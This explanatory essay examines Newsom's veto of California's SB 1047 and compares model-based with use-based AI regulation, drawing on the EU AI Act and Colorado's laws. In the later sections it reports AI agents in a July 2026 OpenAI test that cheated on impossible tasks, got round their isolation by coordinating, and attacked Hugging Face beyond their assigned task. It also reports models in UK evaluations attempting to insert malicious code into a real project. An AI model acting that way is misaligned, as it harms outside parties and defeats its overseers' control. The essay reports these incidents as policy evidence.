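# Newsom's objection that SB 1047 ignored whether AI is deployed in high-risk settings

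## What did the veto message say, and did it describe SB 1047 correctly?

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks from the most expensive AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote it, the legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. In the veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill did "not take into account whether an AI system is deployed in high-risk environments" or "involves critical decision-making or the use of sensitive data". Instead, he wrote, the bill "applies stringent standards to even the most basic functions", provided that "a large system deploys it".

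These two sentences concern a basic choice in AI law. A legislature can attach duties to a model and the developer that trains it, however the model is later used. Or it can attach duties to particular uses, such as hiring or medical care, which puts much of the burden on the deployer, the business or agency that uses a system built on the model. SB 1047 took the first approach, and Newsom faulted it for ignoring how AI systems are used. The objection was prominent at the time. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), a press release issued the same day as the veto, quoted this passage and no other part of the message.

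Newsom's description of SB 1047 could be accurate without being a good reason to veto the bill, and even a good reason may not have been the one he acted on. Accuracy is the easiest of these three points to settle, because anyone can compare his description with the bill's text.

### What the bill required

The Senate passed an early version by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024. Wiener then softened the bill, partly at the request of AI companies. The European Audiovisual Observatory gives the final votes as 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate. The enrolled text, the version sent to the governor, is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

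The bill's main duties applied to a "covered model". Until 2027, a model was covered if its developer had used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations in total to train it and that computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model, meaning trained it further on additional data, became the developer of a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated in June that the most advanced models in existence had used roughly a tenth of the computing that the bill specified.

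From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have reset the operation counts each year, with the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models. The agency could not have lowered the $100 million floor.

Much of the work came before training began. The developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, and had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of training and of every copy under its control. It also had to write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test for the risk of a critical harm, how the tests accounted for later modifications to the model, and under what conditions it would shut the model down. Senior staff had to ensure that the company followed the protocol. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and show the state attorney general the full version on request.

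The bill also required the developer to take three steps before releasing the model or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance. It had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care over safeguards. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model or use it in these ways. After release or such use, the developer had to file a signed compliance statement every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. From 2026, it also had to hire an outside auditor every year.

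The scheme therefore depends on what "critical harm" means. The bill listed four kinds, each of which a covered model or a derivative of one had to cause or materially enable:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, with mass casualties as the result;
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model conducts or gives precise instructions for, with mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage;
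- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it;
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The definition also excluded some harms. Harm from information did not count if an ordinary person could reasonably find that information elsewhere, so a model that only repeated a public chemistry textbook would not have met the definition. Harm from a larger software package did not count if the covered model had not materially contributed to the harm. The harm also had to trace back to the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model.

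The attorney general could sue over violations. A developer faced civil penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training computation for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million at the $100 million minimum. These penalties required actual harm, theft or an imminent threat to public safety. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) says the attorney general could not sue at all unless that condition was met. But the enrolled text lists injunctions separately and without the condition, so it appears to let the attorney general ask a court to order compliance before any harm, theft or threat occurred.

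### The objection against the text

Newsom was right about the first half of his objection. The duties depended on how much computing went into a model, what it cost and who had trained it. A developer owed the same protocol, tests and audit whether hospitals or video game studios ran the model. No duty depended on whether a system made decisions about people's jobs or loans, or on how sensitive the data it handled was.

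SB 1047 did take context into account in a few places. The pre-release duties exempted use for training and evaluation, and the developer's duties did not apply where they strictly conflicted with a federal contract. A developer that carried out a shutdown had to consider whether this would disrupt critical infrastructure, which depends on where people are using the model. "Reasonable care" is also a flexible standard, and a court might have asked which deployments a developer had reason to expect. But the four considerations that the California Legislature listed for judging reasonable care all concern the quality of the protocol and the developer's handling of risk, not the setting of use. These exceptions are small and don't make Newsom's first sentence false.

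SB 1047 did address danger to places like power stations and water systems. The main problem with Newsom's sentence about high-risk settings is that someone who had never seen the bill might conclude otherwise. The bill's definition of critical harm included attacks on critical infrastructure, which it defined as systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, public health or safety. It treated a power grid as something a model might help someone attack, rather than as a place where an operator might install a model. Newsom's other two phrases, about critical decisions and sensitive data, suggest a different class of harm, such as discriminatory hiring or leaked medical records. Such harms would rarely involve mass casualties or $500 million in damage. SB 1047 did not try to prevent them, and it left other laws on them in force.

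The second half of the objection is much weaker. On his blog, thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz replied that the bill "does not restrict functions at all" and deals only with whether a model is safe to release. That is close to correct. A furniture store that pays for access to a covered model and uses it to answer questions about deliveries has trained nothing, so it is not a developer and has no duty to write a protocol, run tests, get an audit or file anything. The model's developer has those duties, but they apply to the model and would be the same if the store had never become a customer. Small AI companies also had none of these duties unless they spent enough on training to cross the thresholds. Brookings says potentially the most widespread misrepresentation of the bill is that it directly applied to startups and academics.

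Mowshowitz slightly overstated his case when he added that a developer is "in the clear" after release, since the bill required yearly audits and reevaluations. Newsom's second sentence was also partly right, because the standards could affect basic functions, though only through the model that performed them. The ban on release applied to the whole model. If a model carried an unreasonable risk of helping someone build a biological weapon, its developer could not offer it for any purpose, even answering delivery questions, until safeguards had reduced the risk. Limiting who could use the model, and how, might have counted as such a safeguard. A company that spent $150 million training a model for a harmless service would also have had to meet all of the bill's requirements.

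Whether the standards were "stringent" is a matter of judgment. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered an earlier and in some ways stricter draft "not onerous". Brookings pointed out that developers would design the details of their own protocols, and that tort law (the law of civil wrongs) already required them to take reasonable care. Still, "stringent" seems a fair word for a published protocol, an annual outside audit and penalties in the tens of millions, which covered developers would have faced. The word doesn't fit businesses like the furniture store, which would have had no new duties under SB 1047. Newsom's phrasing obscures this difference because it describes a "large system" as deploying a function, when in practice a business deploys the system.

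### Three readings of the message

The message is less clear about what Newsom wanted instead of the bill. It supports at least three answers, which would lead to quite different laws.

The first reading is that the law should impose heavy duties on AI in sensitive settings and light duties or none elsewhere. The two sentences about high-risk environments and basic functions suggest this. Fortune (2024) read them this way and reported that Newsom had called for a future bill that focuses only on AI in high-risk environments. The message contains no such call; Fortune presented a criticism as a proposal. Other bills that Newsom signed that month give this reading some support, including SB 1120, which governs how health insurers use AI to review claims for care. But Newsom also signed AB 2013, which requires AI developers to publish information about their training data and, apart from a few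 exempt purposes, applies regardless of where the system is deployed, so he evidently had no general objection to rules that don't depend on the setting.

More of the message supports a second reading, that SB 1047 was wrong to use training cost as a stand-in for danger when the state should measure what models can do. Newsom described the key question as whether to set the threshold by "the cost and number of computations" or to "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". He later rejected any solution that is "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. His office announced the same day that outside experts would produce such an analysis of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, which suggests that he did not care only about where AI is used.

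Newsom overstated the contrast. SB 1047 used computing power and cost to decide which developers had to assess their models for dangerous capabilities. It also required the agency that reset the operation thresholds to set them to cover models posing a significant risk of critical harm. His criticism does apply to the thresholds themselves. The Assembly committee had conceded in June that models trained with 10^25 operations might one day be capable of a critical harm, and that models at 10^26 "may end up being completely harmless". The agency could raise or lower the operation threshold each year, but a dangerous model that cost $40 million to train from scratch would have stayed outside the bill until the legislature changed the law.

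That gap leads to the third reading, that the bill should have covered small models too. Newsom warned of a "false sense of security" from a law "focusing only on the most expensive and large-scale models", and added that "smaller, specialized models" might be as dangerous or more so. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) put this point first. thezvi quotes Samuel Hammond, who concluded that Newsom wanted a bill covering all AI models, big and small. He also quotes the reporters Ben Fritz and Preetika Rana, who combined this reading with the first one, writing that small models sometimes handle electrical grids and medical records while large ones sometimes handle customer service. The complaint describes the bill almost exactly. The one notable exception is that the bill legally protected employees of a covered developer who reported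 a dangerous model to the state, even if that model fell below the thresholds.

Some of these wishes are compatible. A law could cover small models and still sort its duties by use, or it could test models of every size for dangerous capabilities. But sorting by use and sorting by capability would lead to different laws. A test of whether a model can help design a pathogen gives the same result in a hospital as in a furniture store, so a law built on such tests would take no more account of "high-risk environments" than SB 1047 did. Newsom did not choose between the two approaches in the message. Nor did he use the term "use-based" or mention the European Union, though commentators soon cited its AI Act as the model for what he seemed to want. Those labels come from Mowshowitz and others, and they fit only the reading in which Newsom wanted duties sorted by use.

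In the veto message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before it acts, wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted", and allowed that a California-only approach "may well be warranted". So he did not veto the bill on the grounds that catastrophic risk is imaginary or that only the federal government should address it. He did insist that state rules rest on "empirical evidence and science", but that condition concerns how legislators choose a threshold and has little to do with where a system is deployed.

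## What is the case for regulating AI by its use?

Newsom's objection that SB 1047 ignored whether AI is deployed in high-risk settings echoed an argument the bill's opponents had been making for months. According to Communications of the ACM, Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill partly because it regulated the development of models instead of their harmful uses. Brookings accused opponents of misrepresenting much else in the bill, but treated this point as a genuine disagreement about how to regulate technology.

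### Systems, not models

The journalist Timothy Lee made the argument the day after the veto, in Understanding AI's *Governor Newsom vetoed California's most controversial AI safety bill* (2024). Lee thinks lawmakers should regulate AI systems, not AI models. A model is a component that reaches consumers only after a company combines it with other parts to make a product, such as a chatbot, a medical diagnostic tool or a self-driving car.

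Lee asks readers to imagine that lawmakers in 1984 are worried that terrorists might use computer chips to detonate bombs remotely and that voyeurs might hide tiny digital cameras in locker rooms. A legislator proposes that Intel and Motorola test each new chip before shipping it and certify, in SB 1047's wording, that they have taken reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Lee argues that testing the chip could not establish whether it was dangerous, because the same image sensor can go into an ordinary phone or a spy camera, and the danger depends on the design of the whole device.

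Lee would want to know whether an AI system can act in the physical world, who its customers are and whether a person checks its decisions. The company that trained the model often can't answer these questions because it doesn't know what others will build with it, but a company that sells a diagnostic tool can. The best reason to prefer a use-based rule is probably that it puts the duty on the business that has the information to carry it out.

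Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, made a similar case in TIME a month before the veto (*The Problem With California's AI Bill*, 2024). He compared an AI model to an electric motor, which can drive a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and argued for regulating the blender rather than the motor. His earlier letter, *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024), predicts that if the law made motor manufacturers liable for every harmful use, they would shut down or make motors too small to be useful. This would prevent the bombs but also deprive the public of blenders and dialysis machines.

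Some of this misses the bill that reached Newsom. Ng objects that no company can guarantee that nobody will misuse its technology, but SB 1047 required reasonable care, not a guarantee. The argument has more force for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter. Ng notes that there is no known way to stop people from fine-tuning such a model to remove its safety training. Lee concluded that SB 1047 came "pretty close" to banning large open-weight models, because it left the original developer responsible for versions that other people made. (The bill's threshold for fine-tuning did put a limit on that responsibility.)

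The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, whom Newsom enlisted as an adviser on the day of the veto, was more concerned about harms that SB 1047 left out. Li (2024), in *'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill will harm...*, objected that the bill set an arbitrary threshold and did nothing about bias or deepfakes. Neither harm requires a model that cost $100 million. A cheap program that ranks job applicants can discriminate against thousands of people, and a rule about hiring software applies to that program whatever its size.

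All these arguments rely on the assumption that a model, like a chip or a motor, has no serious dangers of its own. Mowshowitz and other supporters of SB 1047 reject that assumption.

### How a use-based law works

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is the best-known attempt to regulate AI by use. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide, describes the law's four levels of risk. The law bans nine practices, including social scoring, and imposes heavy duties on "high-risk" systems. It requires some other systems to disclose that they are AI, and imposes no rules on most AI.

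Suppose a software company licenses a language model, uses it to build a program that ranks job applicants, and sells the program to a supermarket chain. The software company is the "provider" of the AI system, even though another company trained the model. The supermarket chain is the "deployer".

Under the EU AI Act, classification starts from a system's "intended purpose". The amended text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines this as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation, including the context and conditions of that use. So a provider that advertises its product to recruiters can't avoid the rules by calling it a general assistant in the manual.

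The provider then compares that purpose with two lists. One covers products that already need safety approval under EU law, such as medical devices and lifts. The other, Annex III, deals with eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, but the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) points out that it covers only specified uses within them. Sorting job applications is one of those uses. A provider can claim an exemption if its system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but not if the system profiles people. Our ranking program would almost certainly not qualify.

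The software company must therefore do the following before it sells the program:

- run a risk-management process and check that its data are suitable;
- write technical documentation and instructions, and build in logging and a way for people to oversee the system;
- meet standards of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity;
- assess whether the system conforms to the Act, which for most Annex III uses it may do itself, and register the system.

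The provider also has to monitor the program after sale and report serious incidents. The supermarket chain has fewer duties. It must follow the instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the program, keep the logs, and tell workers and applicants that it is using the system. If a business takes a general chatbot and gives it a high-risk purpose that its maker never intended, that business becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. This rule addresses the problem that Lee and Ng raise by moving the duties to whoever chose the dangerous use.

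None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules for Annex III uses now start on December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products on August 2, 2028. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. The European standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025, and the first standard appeared only in October 2026.

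### The part of the EU law that regulates models

The AI Act is only partly based on use, contrary to the common picture. The Commission's original 2021 proposal sorted AI by levels of risk, but the Council and the Parliament then added a chapter on general-purpose models, which the Act regulates "according to their capabilities", in the words of the European Parliament's summary.

The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models regardless of who uses the models or why. Every developer that puts such a model on the EU market has some duties, such as documenting the model and publishing a summary of its training data. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, though a developer can contest this and the Commission can designate models below that threshold. Developers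 of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

These duties resemble SB 1047's but apply at a lower level of training compute. The EU threshold is 10^25 operations, compared with 10^26 in SB 1047, and it has no minimum cost. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations for $40 million would have been outside SB 1047 but is presumed to pose systemic risk in the EU. The most advanced models were already around the EU threshold in June 2024, according to the California Assembly committee's estimate.

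The EU AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, and the law firm Steptoe notes that the Digital Omnibus did not delay it. So as of December 2026, the part of the Act that resembles SB 1047 is in force, but most of the use-based rules that critics of SB 1047 might have preferred are not.

### Colorado's law

The American example, Colorado's SB 24-205 (usually called SB 205), met with more difficulty. Colorado enacted it in May 2024, while California was still debating SB 1047. In July, the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) wrote that Colorado regulated AI by business sector or application, while SB 1047 regulated it by the model's complexity. SB 205 covered systems that make, or help to make, "consequential decisions" about people in areas such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. Developers and deployers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent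 algorithmic discrimination. Deployers would also have needed a risk-management program and impact assessments.

SB 205 never took effect. Legislators postponed it to June 30, 2026, and a federal court blocked its enforcement in April 2026 while a lawsuit continued, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). On May 14, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), which covers consequential decisions made from January 1, 2027. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned in May that a pending challenge by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, could delay that date, but the date had not changed as of late November.

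The new law still regulates AI by its use but requires much less. Developers must tell deployers what a system is for, what its known limits are and how to use it properly. Deployers must tell people when software materially influences a consequential decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain the software's role, and the person can ask for human review where commercially reasonable. The new law drops the broad duty to prevent discrimination, but older discrimination laws still apply.

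### Three cases

In the table, the large model took 2 × 10^26 operations and $150 million to train, so it exceeds every threshold. The small model is specialized and cost a few hundred thousand dollars.

| Case | SB 1047 | EU high-risk rules (from December 2027) | EU systemic-risk rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model answers a store's customers | Covers the developer | No | Cover the developer |
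| Small model helps run a power grid or sort emergency patients | No | Yes, if the task is on the list | No |
| Large model stays inside its developer's laboratory | Covers the developer | Usually no | Largely no |

Newsom had the customer-service case in mind when he wrote about "the most basic functions". The EU's AI Act treats it much as SB 1047 would have. A furniture store that uses a chatbot has no high-risk duties, though the chatbot has to make clear to customers that they are dealing with a machine. The model's developer has to test the model and manage its risks even if all its customers are furniture stores. Newsom's objection to SB 1047 would therefore apply to this part of the Act too.

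Newsom's objection is strongest for the small model. SB 1047 would not have covered it in any setting, and the EU's model rules don't either, because it is neither general-purpose nor large. The EU's high-risk rules can apply to it. On a power grid, they cover safety components, so a system that warns of dangerous equipment failures probably qualifies, while one that forecasts demand for billing does not. Annex III explicitly lists emergency patient triage. A public hospital would also have to assess a triage system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, a duty from which the Act exempts critical infrastructure. Colorado's replacement law would probably cover the triage system, since it affects individuals' access to health care, but it would not cover the power grid software, which makes no decision about a particular person.

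In the laboratory case, suppose the developer uses the model to write software and run research, without selling access to anyone. SB 1047's duties would have applied, because they covered this kind of internal use as well as release. Writing software is not on the EU's list of high-risk uses, although the high-risk rules would apply if the company used the model to screen its own job applicants. The EU's rules for models mainly apply once a developer puts a model on the market, and the Act excludes earlier research and development. Colorado's new law has a similar gap because its definition of "developer" leaves out a company that builds a system for internal purposes and doesn't offer it to others for consequential decisions.

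### Who pays?

Use-based rules can apply to any employer that screens applicants with software, whereas SB 1047's main duties would have applied to a few companies that spend enormous sums on training. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, notes that Colorado's replacement law covers nonprofits and has no exemption for small organizations.

After the veto, two writers who had disagreed about SB 1047 both warned that requirements on the use of AI would pile up. Dean Ball, a libertarian-minded critic of the bill, gave an example from California in Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*. An executive order of Newsom's already required companies that wanted state contracts to document all their uses of generative AI. Ball feared that more such requirements would follow, because officials can so easily add another disclosure form or impact assessment. Mowshowitz, who supported SB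 1047, predicted on thezvi that use-based laws would create an ever-longer list of things that deployers must ensure their AI does or doesn't do, often as absolute demands instead of a duty of reasonable care. He thought the startups and open-source developers who had fought SB 1047 would come to regret it, and offered the EU AI Act as a preview.

Events since then mostly support them on the burden. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* says many in the technology industry feared that SB 205 would deter companies from doing business in the state, and legislators cut the law back before anyone had to comply with it. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology and banking groups, among others, asked the state attorney general this fall to revisit his proposed rules for the milder version, partly because they would have so little time to prepare. In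 Europe, Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) calls the Digital Omnibus more cosmetic than real, arguing that it keeps the excessive demands on high-risk systems and only gives Brussels more time.

This evidence shows complaints but doesn't measure costs. Mowshowitz's forecast was also too gloomy in one respect, since SB 205 did use a standard of reasonable care. Use-based rules also don't have to cover everyone. California's own regulations on automated decisions, which also start on January 1, 2027, generally exempt businesses with less than about $28 million in annual revenue unless they handle or sell a lot of personal data. They also apply only where software substantially replaces human judgment. But each exemption leaves some people without protection, such as applicants whom a small company's software wrongly rejects. SB 1047 would have cost small businesses little,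 partly because it did nothing about such cases.

Lee accepts much of the warning about costs. In Understanding AI, he concedes that rules for systems "could easily wind up being stricter and more burdensome" for companies that sell AI products. He also shares some of Ball's concerns and grants that SB 1047 was a light-touch bill in some ways. But he thinks how much to regulate is a separate question from what to regulate. He would rather people debate particular products, including whether to ease approval of AI-powered medical apps, which would mean less regulation.

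## Do catastrophic risks depend on where a model is deployed?

Lee's comparison of AI models to computer chips works only if a model poses no serious danger until someone builds a product around it. For discrimination in hiring, that is roughly true. Supporters of SB 1047 thought it was false for the harms that the bill addressed, such as biological weapons and attacks on power grids. Their reply to Newsom amounts to this argument:

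1. A capable general-purpose model can serve many purposes, and people can quickly switch it from a harmless purpose to a harmful one.
2. Criminals, terrorists and hostile governments will ignore legal limits on use.
3. Nobody can recall a model after thieves have copied it or its developer has published its weights, meaning its trained parameters.
4. Harm can begin while the developer is still testing the model or using it internally.
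5. Therefore only the developer can act in time, and the law should give the developer duties before release.

Mowshowitz came closest to making the whole argument. He wrote on thezvi that the public will use a released model for whatever it can do, that telling hackers or rival nations how they may use an open-weight model is pointless, and that "you can't take the model back". He concluded that only developers could hope to prevent a catastrophe without "massive intrusions into everything". He didn't discuss harm during testing, but he implied that it could happen, because he thought the danger came from creating highly capable AI and not from any particular use of it. He also worried about future AI systems that act on their own and are smarter than the people trying to restrict them, whereas a rule about use depends on there being a human user whom a court can punish.

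The bill's author and sponsors relied less on this argument. In his office's press release, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener said that nobody can enforce AI companies' voluntary commitments, which is a reason to put binding duties on developers. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the three sponsors, warned that catastrophic threats may appear quickly, which is a reason to act early. The release also cites a survey in which 73 percent of AI researchers expressed substantial or extreme concern about dangerous groups getting hold of AI. None of these statements directly answered Newsom's point about high-risk environments. Wiener instead complained that the veto message faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough.

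Much of the argument is uncontroversial. Lee and Ng agree that a model can serve many purposes, and nobody disputes that developers can't control weights once they are published. The claim that misusers will ignore the law is also plausible, but it applies only to people who intend harm. A hospital or an electricity company will generally obey limits on use, so those limits can still prevent accidents. The conclusion that only the developer can act in time is the weakest part of the argument.

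### An email that the model cannot judge

The best counter-argument is in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published six months before the veto. They argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying the context in which people use it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is the phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a malicious link or attachment. The email might mention an urgent project deadline and ask the reader to click a link, as an ordinary office message could. The fraud is in the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to, so a developer could stop its model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all. They find the same pattern in bioterrorism and propaganda. Most of what a would-be bioterrorist would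 ask a model concerns biology in general, and a propagandist can request an accurate news summary and add the misleading part later.

They conclude that most defenses against misuse belong outside the model, at the point where attackers use its output. An email scanner, for example, can catch phishing whether a person or a model wrote it. They also want regulators to consider marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can already do with a search engine or an older model. SB 1047 included a version of this idea by not counting harm from information that was already easy to find.

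This argument weakens the case for SB 1047 more for some harms than for others. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their essay is mainly about misuse and applies less strongly to accidents. They also make an exception for content that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children. The email example supports the argument best when the model supplies one innocent-looking piece of a larger crime. An AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself, might do the whole job, from finding a weakness in a network to breaking in. Its developer can then see much more of what is going on. The purpose may still be unclear, because companies hire security firms to test their networks by attacking them, and such a firm may give an agent much the same instructions as a criminal would.

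A developer doesn't have to resolve that ambiguity if refusing does little harm. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this in a footnote about nude images. They consider a blanket refusal worthwhile even though a model can't tell whether the person in the picture consented, whereas a refusal to write any email would be hard to justify. Advanced hacking and work with dangerous pathogens seem closer to the nude images. Relatively few people have a legitimate need for help with them, and a company can check who those people are if it runs the model on its own servers, but not once the weights are public.

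Mowshowitz called danger a property of models, while Narayanan and Kapoor denied that safety is one. Both could be right, because a model's capabilities depend largely on the model itself, but their consequences also depend on who has access to it, what tools it has and how well its targets defend themselves. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) uses "downstream" for traditional safety engineering, such as assessing a self-driving car on particular roads in particular weather, and "upstream" for work on a model's general dangers, such as its ability to evade human control. The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe took a similar middle position in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. He argued that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the setting where people deploy it.

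Narayanan and Kapoor also support red teaming, in which testers try to make a model cause harm, as an early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do, such as automating cyberattacks. They would rather have outsiders run these tests, because a developer has little reason to look hard for misuse that it can't prevent. SB 1047 left the testing to developers but required records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat it. Neither red teaming nor their other proposals, such as requiring companies that host models to monitor and report misuse, depend on whether the customer is a hospital or a furniture store. So the essay is a serious challenge to SB 1047, but it gives little support to Newsom's complaint about high-risk environments.

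### A break-in during a test

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit flaws in software. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and many of the agents given them looked for ways to cheat. Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face, an outside platform for sharing AI models.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how this happened. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate on a shared message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. About 700 took part in the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Some recognized that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined it anyway.

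Two of the investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove confidential information from their report. They had so many records to review that they had to rely heavily on AI tools that they call "often-unreliable". These limits cast more doubt on the exact figures than on the basic account of what happened.

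The break-in is strong evidence that harm can begin before any deployment. No customer had deployed these agents in a hospital or a power station, and nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face, so a use-based rule would have had no misuser to deter. The email example doesn't apply either, because no human was hiding a malicious purpose from the model.

That case was one of several. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations that summer, mostly by basic means. One set of tests took place at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. The most serious incident there was an attempt to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, according to Lagonsin (2026) in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*.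 AISI had deliberately run the tests with internet access and without the usual filters against misuse, so it was in a better position than the developer to prevent harm.

The Hugging Face break-in also shows a gap in SB 1047. The bill's pre-release duties exempted evaluation, so OpenAI could have run the same test without first assessing the models for critical harm. If the models exceeded the bill's thresholds, OpenAI would still have needed a safety protocol and the ability to shut down every copy it controlled. It is hard to know whether these requirements would have prevented the attack or only shortened it. The break-in seems to have fallen far short of the bill's definition of a critical harm.

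The setting mattered in July too, since better isolation of the agents might have stopped them from coordinating. A defender of Newsom's objection could therefore say that a laboratory testing hacking agents is a high-risk environment, and that lawmakers should treat it as one. That seems right, but the resulting rule would look a lot like SB 1047, since it would bind the developer, apply before release and be based on what the model can do.

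### Three models on the same network

AISI published more controlled evidence on December 1, 2026. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* describes AISI's tests of three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that is the hardest the institute has built. In April, a model had for the first time completed AISI's earlier simulation of a small, weakly defended network. Zero Energy has stronger security, and its builders did not deliberately include a way in.

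In a UK cyber test, GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its attempts, and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the median cost of a successful run as $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The median time fell from 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra to 15.4 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

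All three models faced the same network, so the change from failing every attempt to succeeding every time must come largely from the models. This is clear evidence that dangerous capability is a property of a model and that a developer or a government can measure it before release, since AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra.

The test did not show how often the same models would succeed in less favorable conditions. AISI had switched off the safeguards that restrict hacking, and warned that the results don't reflect public use. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI didn't test how much each of these conditions mattered, but they plausibly mattered a great deal.

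None of these conditions depends on what kind of business uses the model. The developer controls the safeguards, which offer little protection if someone steals the weights, so the test is more realistic for a stolen model than for a public chatbot. The owner of the target network decides whether to employ defenders and is responsible for setup errors. A law that classified AI systems by use, such as screening job applicants or running power grids, would not change these conditions.

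The official advice after the test fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view better. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organizations to expose less to the internet and to patch software within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). These defenses are outside the model and help against every attacker. They are the best reason to doubt that only the developer can act in time. Still, the developer can act earlier than anyone else, and after July it is hard to argue that the law should wait until a customer deploys the model.

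### Small models and aging thresholds

If Newsom was right that small models might be as dangerous as the ones SB 1047 covered, the bill's thresholds are flawed, whether or not it should have considered high-risk environments.

The veto message's claim that smaller models may become as dangerous as the large ones SB 1047 targeted is probably right for general-purpose models, but only after a delay. The AI researcher Ashwinee Panda, quoted on thezvi, called this part of the message "remarkably prescient" because of distillation, a technique for training a small model to imitate a large one. Epoch AI, a research group, found in its review of 2025 that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the most advanced models on several general measures. The delay may differ for hacking or biology. A specialized model could also be more dangerous than a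 large general one at its single task, but these measurements don't show that.

Prices suggest the same trend. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of Epoch AI research, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In early 2025, a model could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, another model did as well for $0.0004 a question. The exact rate is uncertain, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from about threefold to a thousandfold a year, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance.

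These figures measure the cost of running models, while SB 1047 counted the computation used to train them, and the two can fall at different rates. Some of the drop in price comes from competition and cheaper chips, but some comes from better methods that let developers get the same ability from a smaller model.

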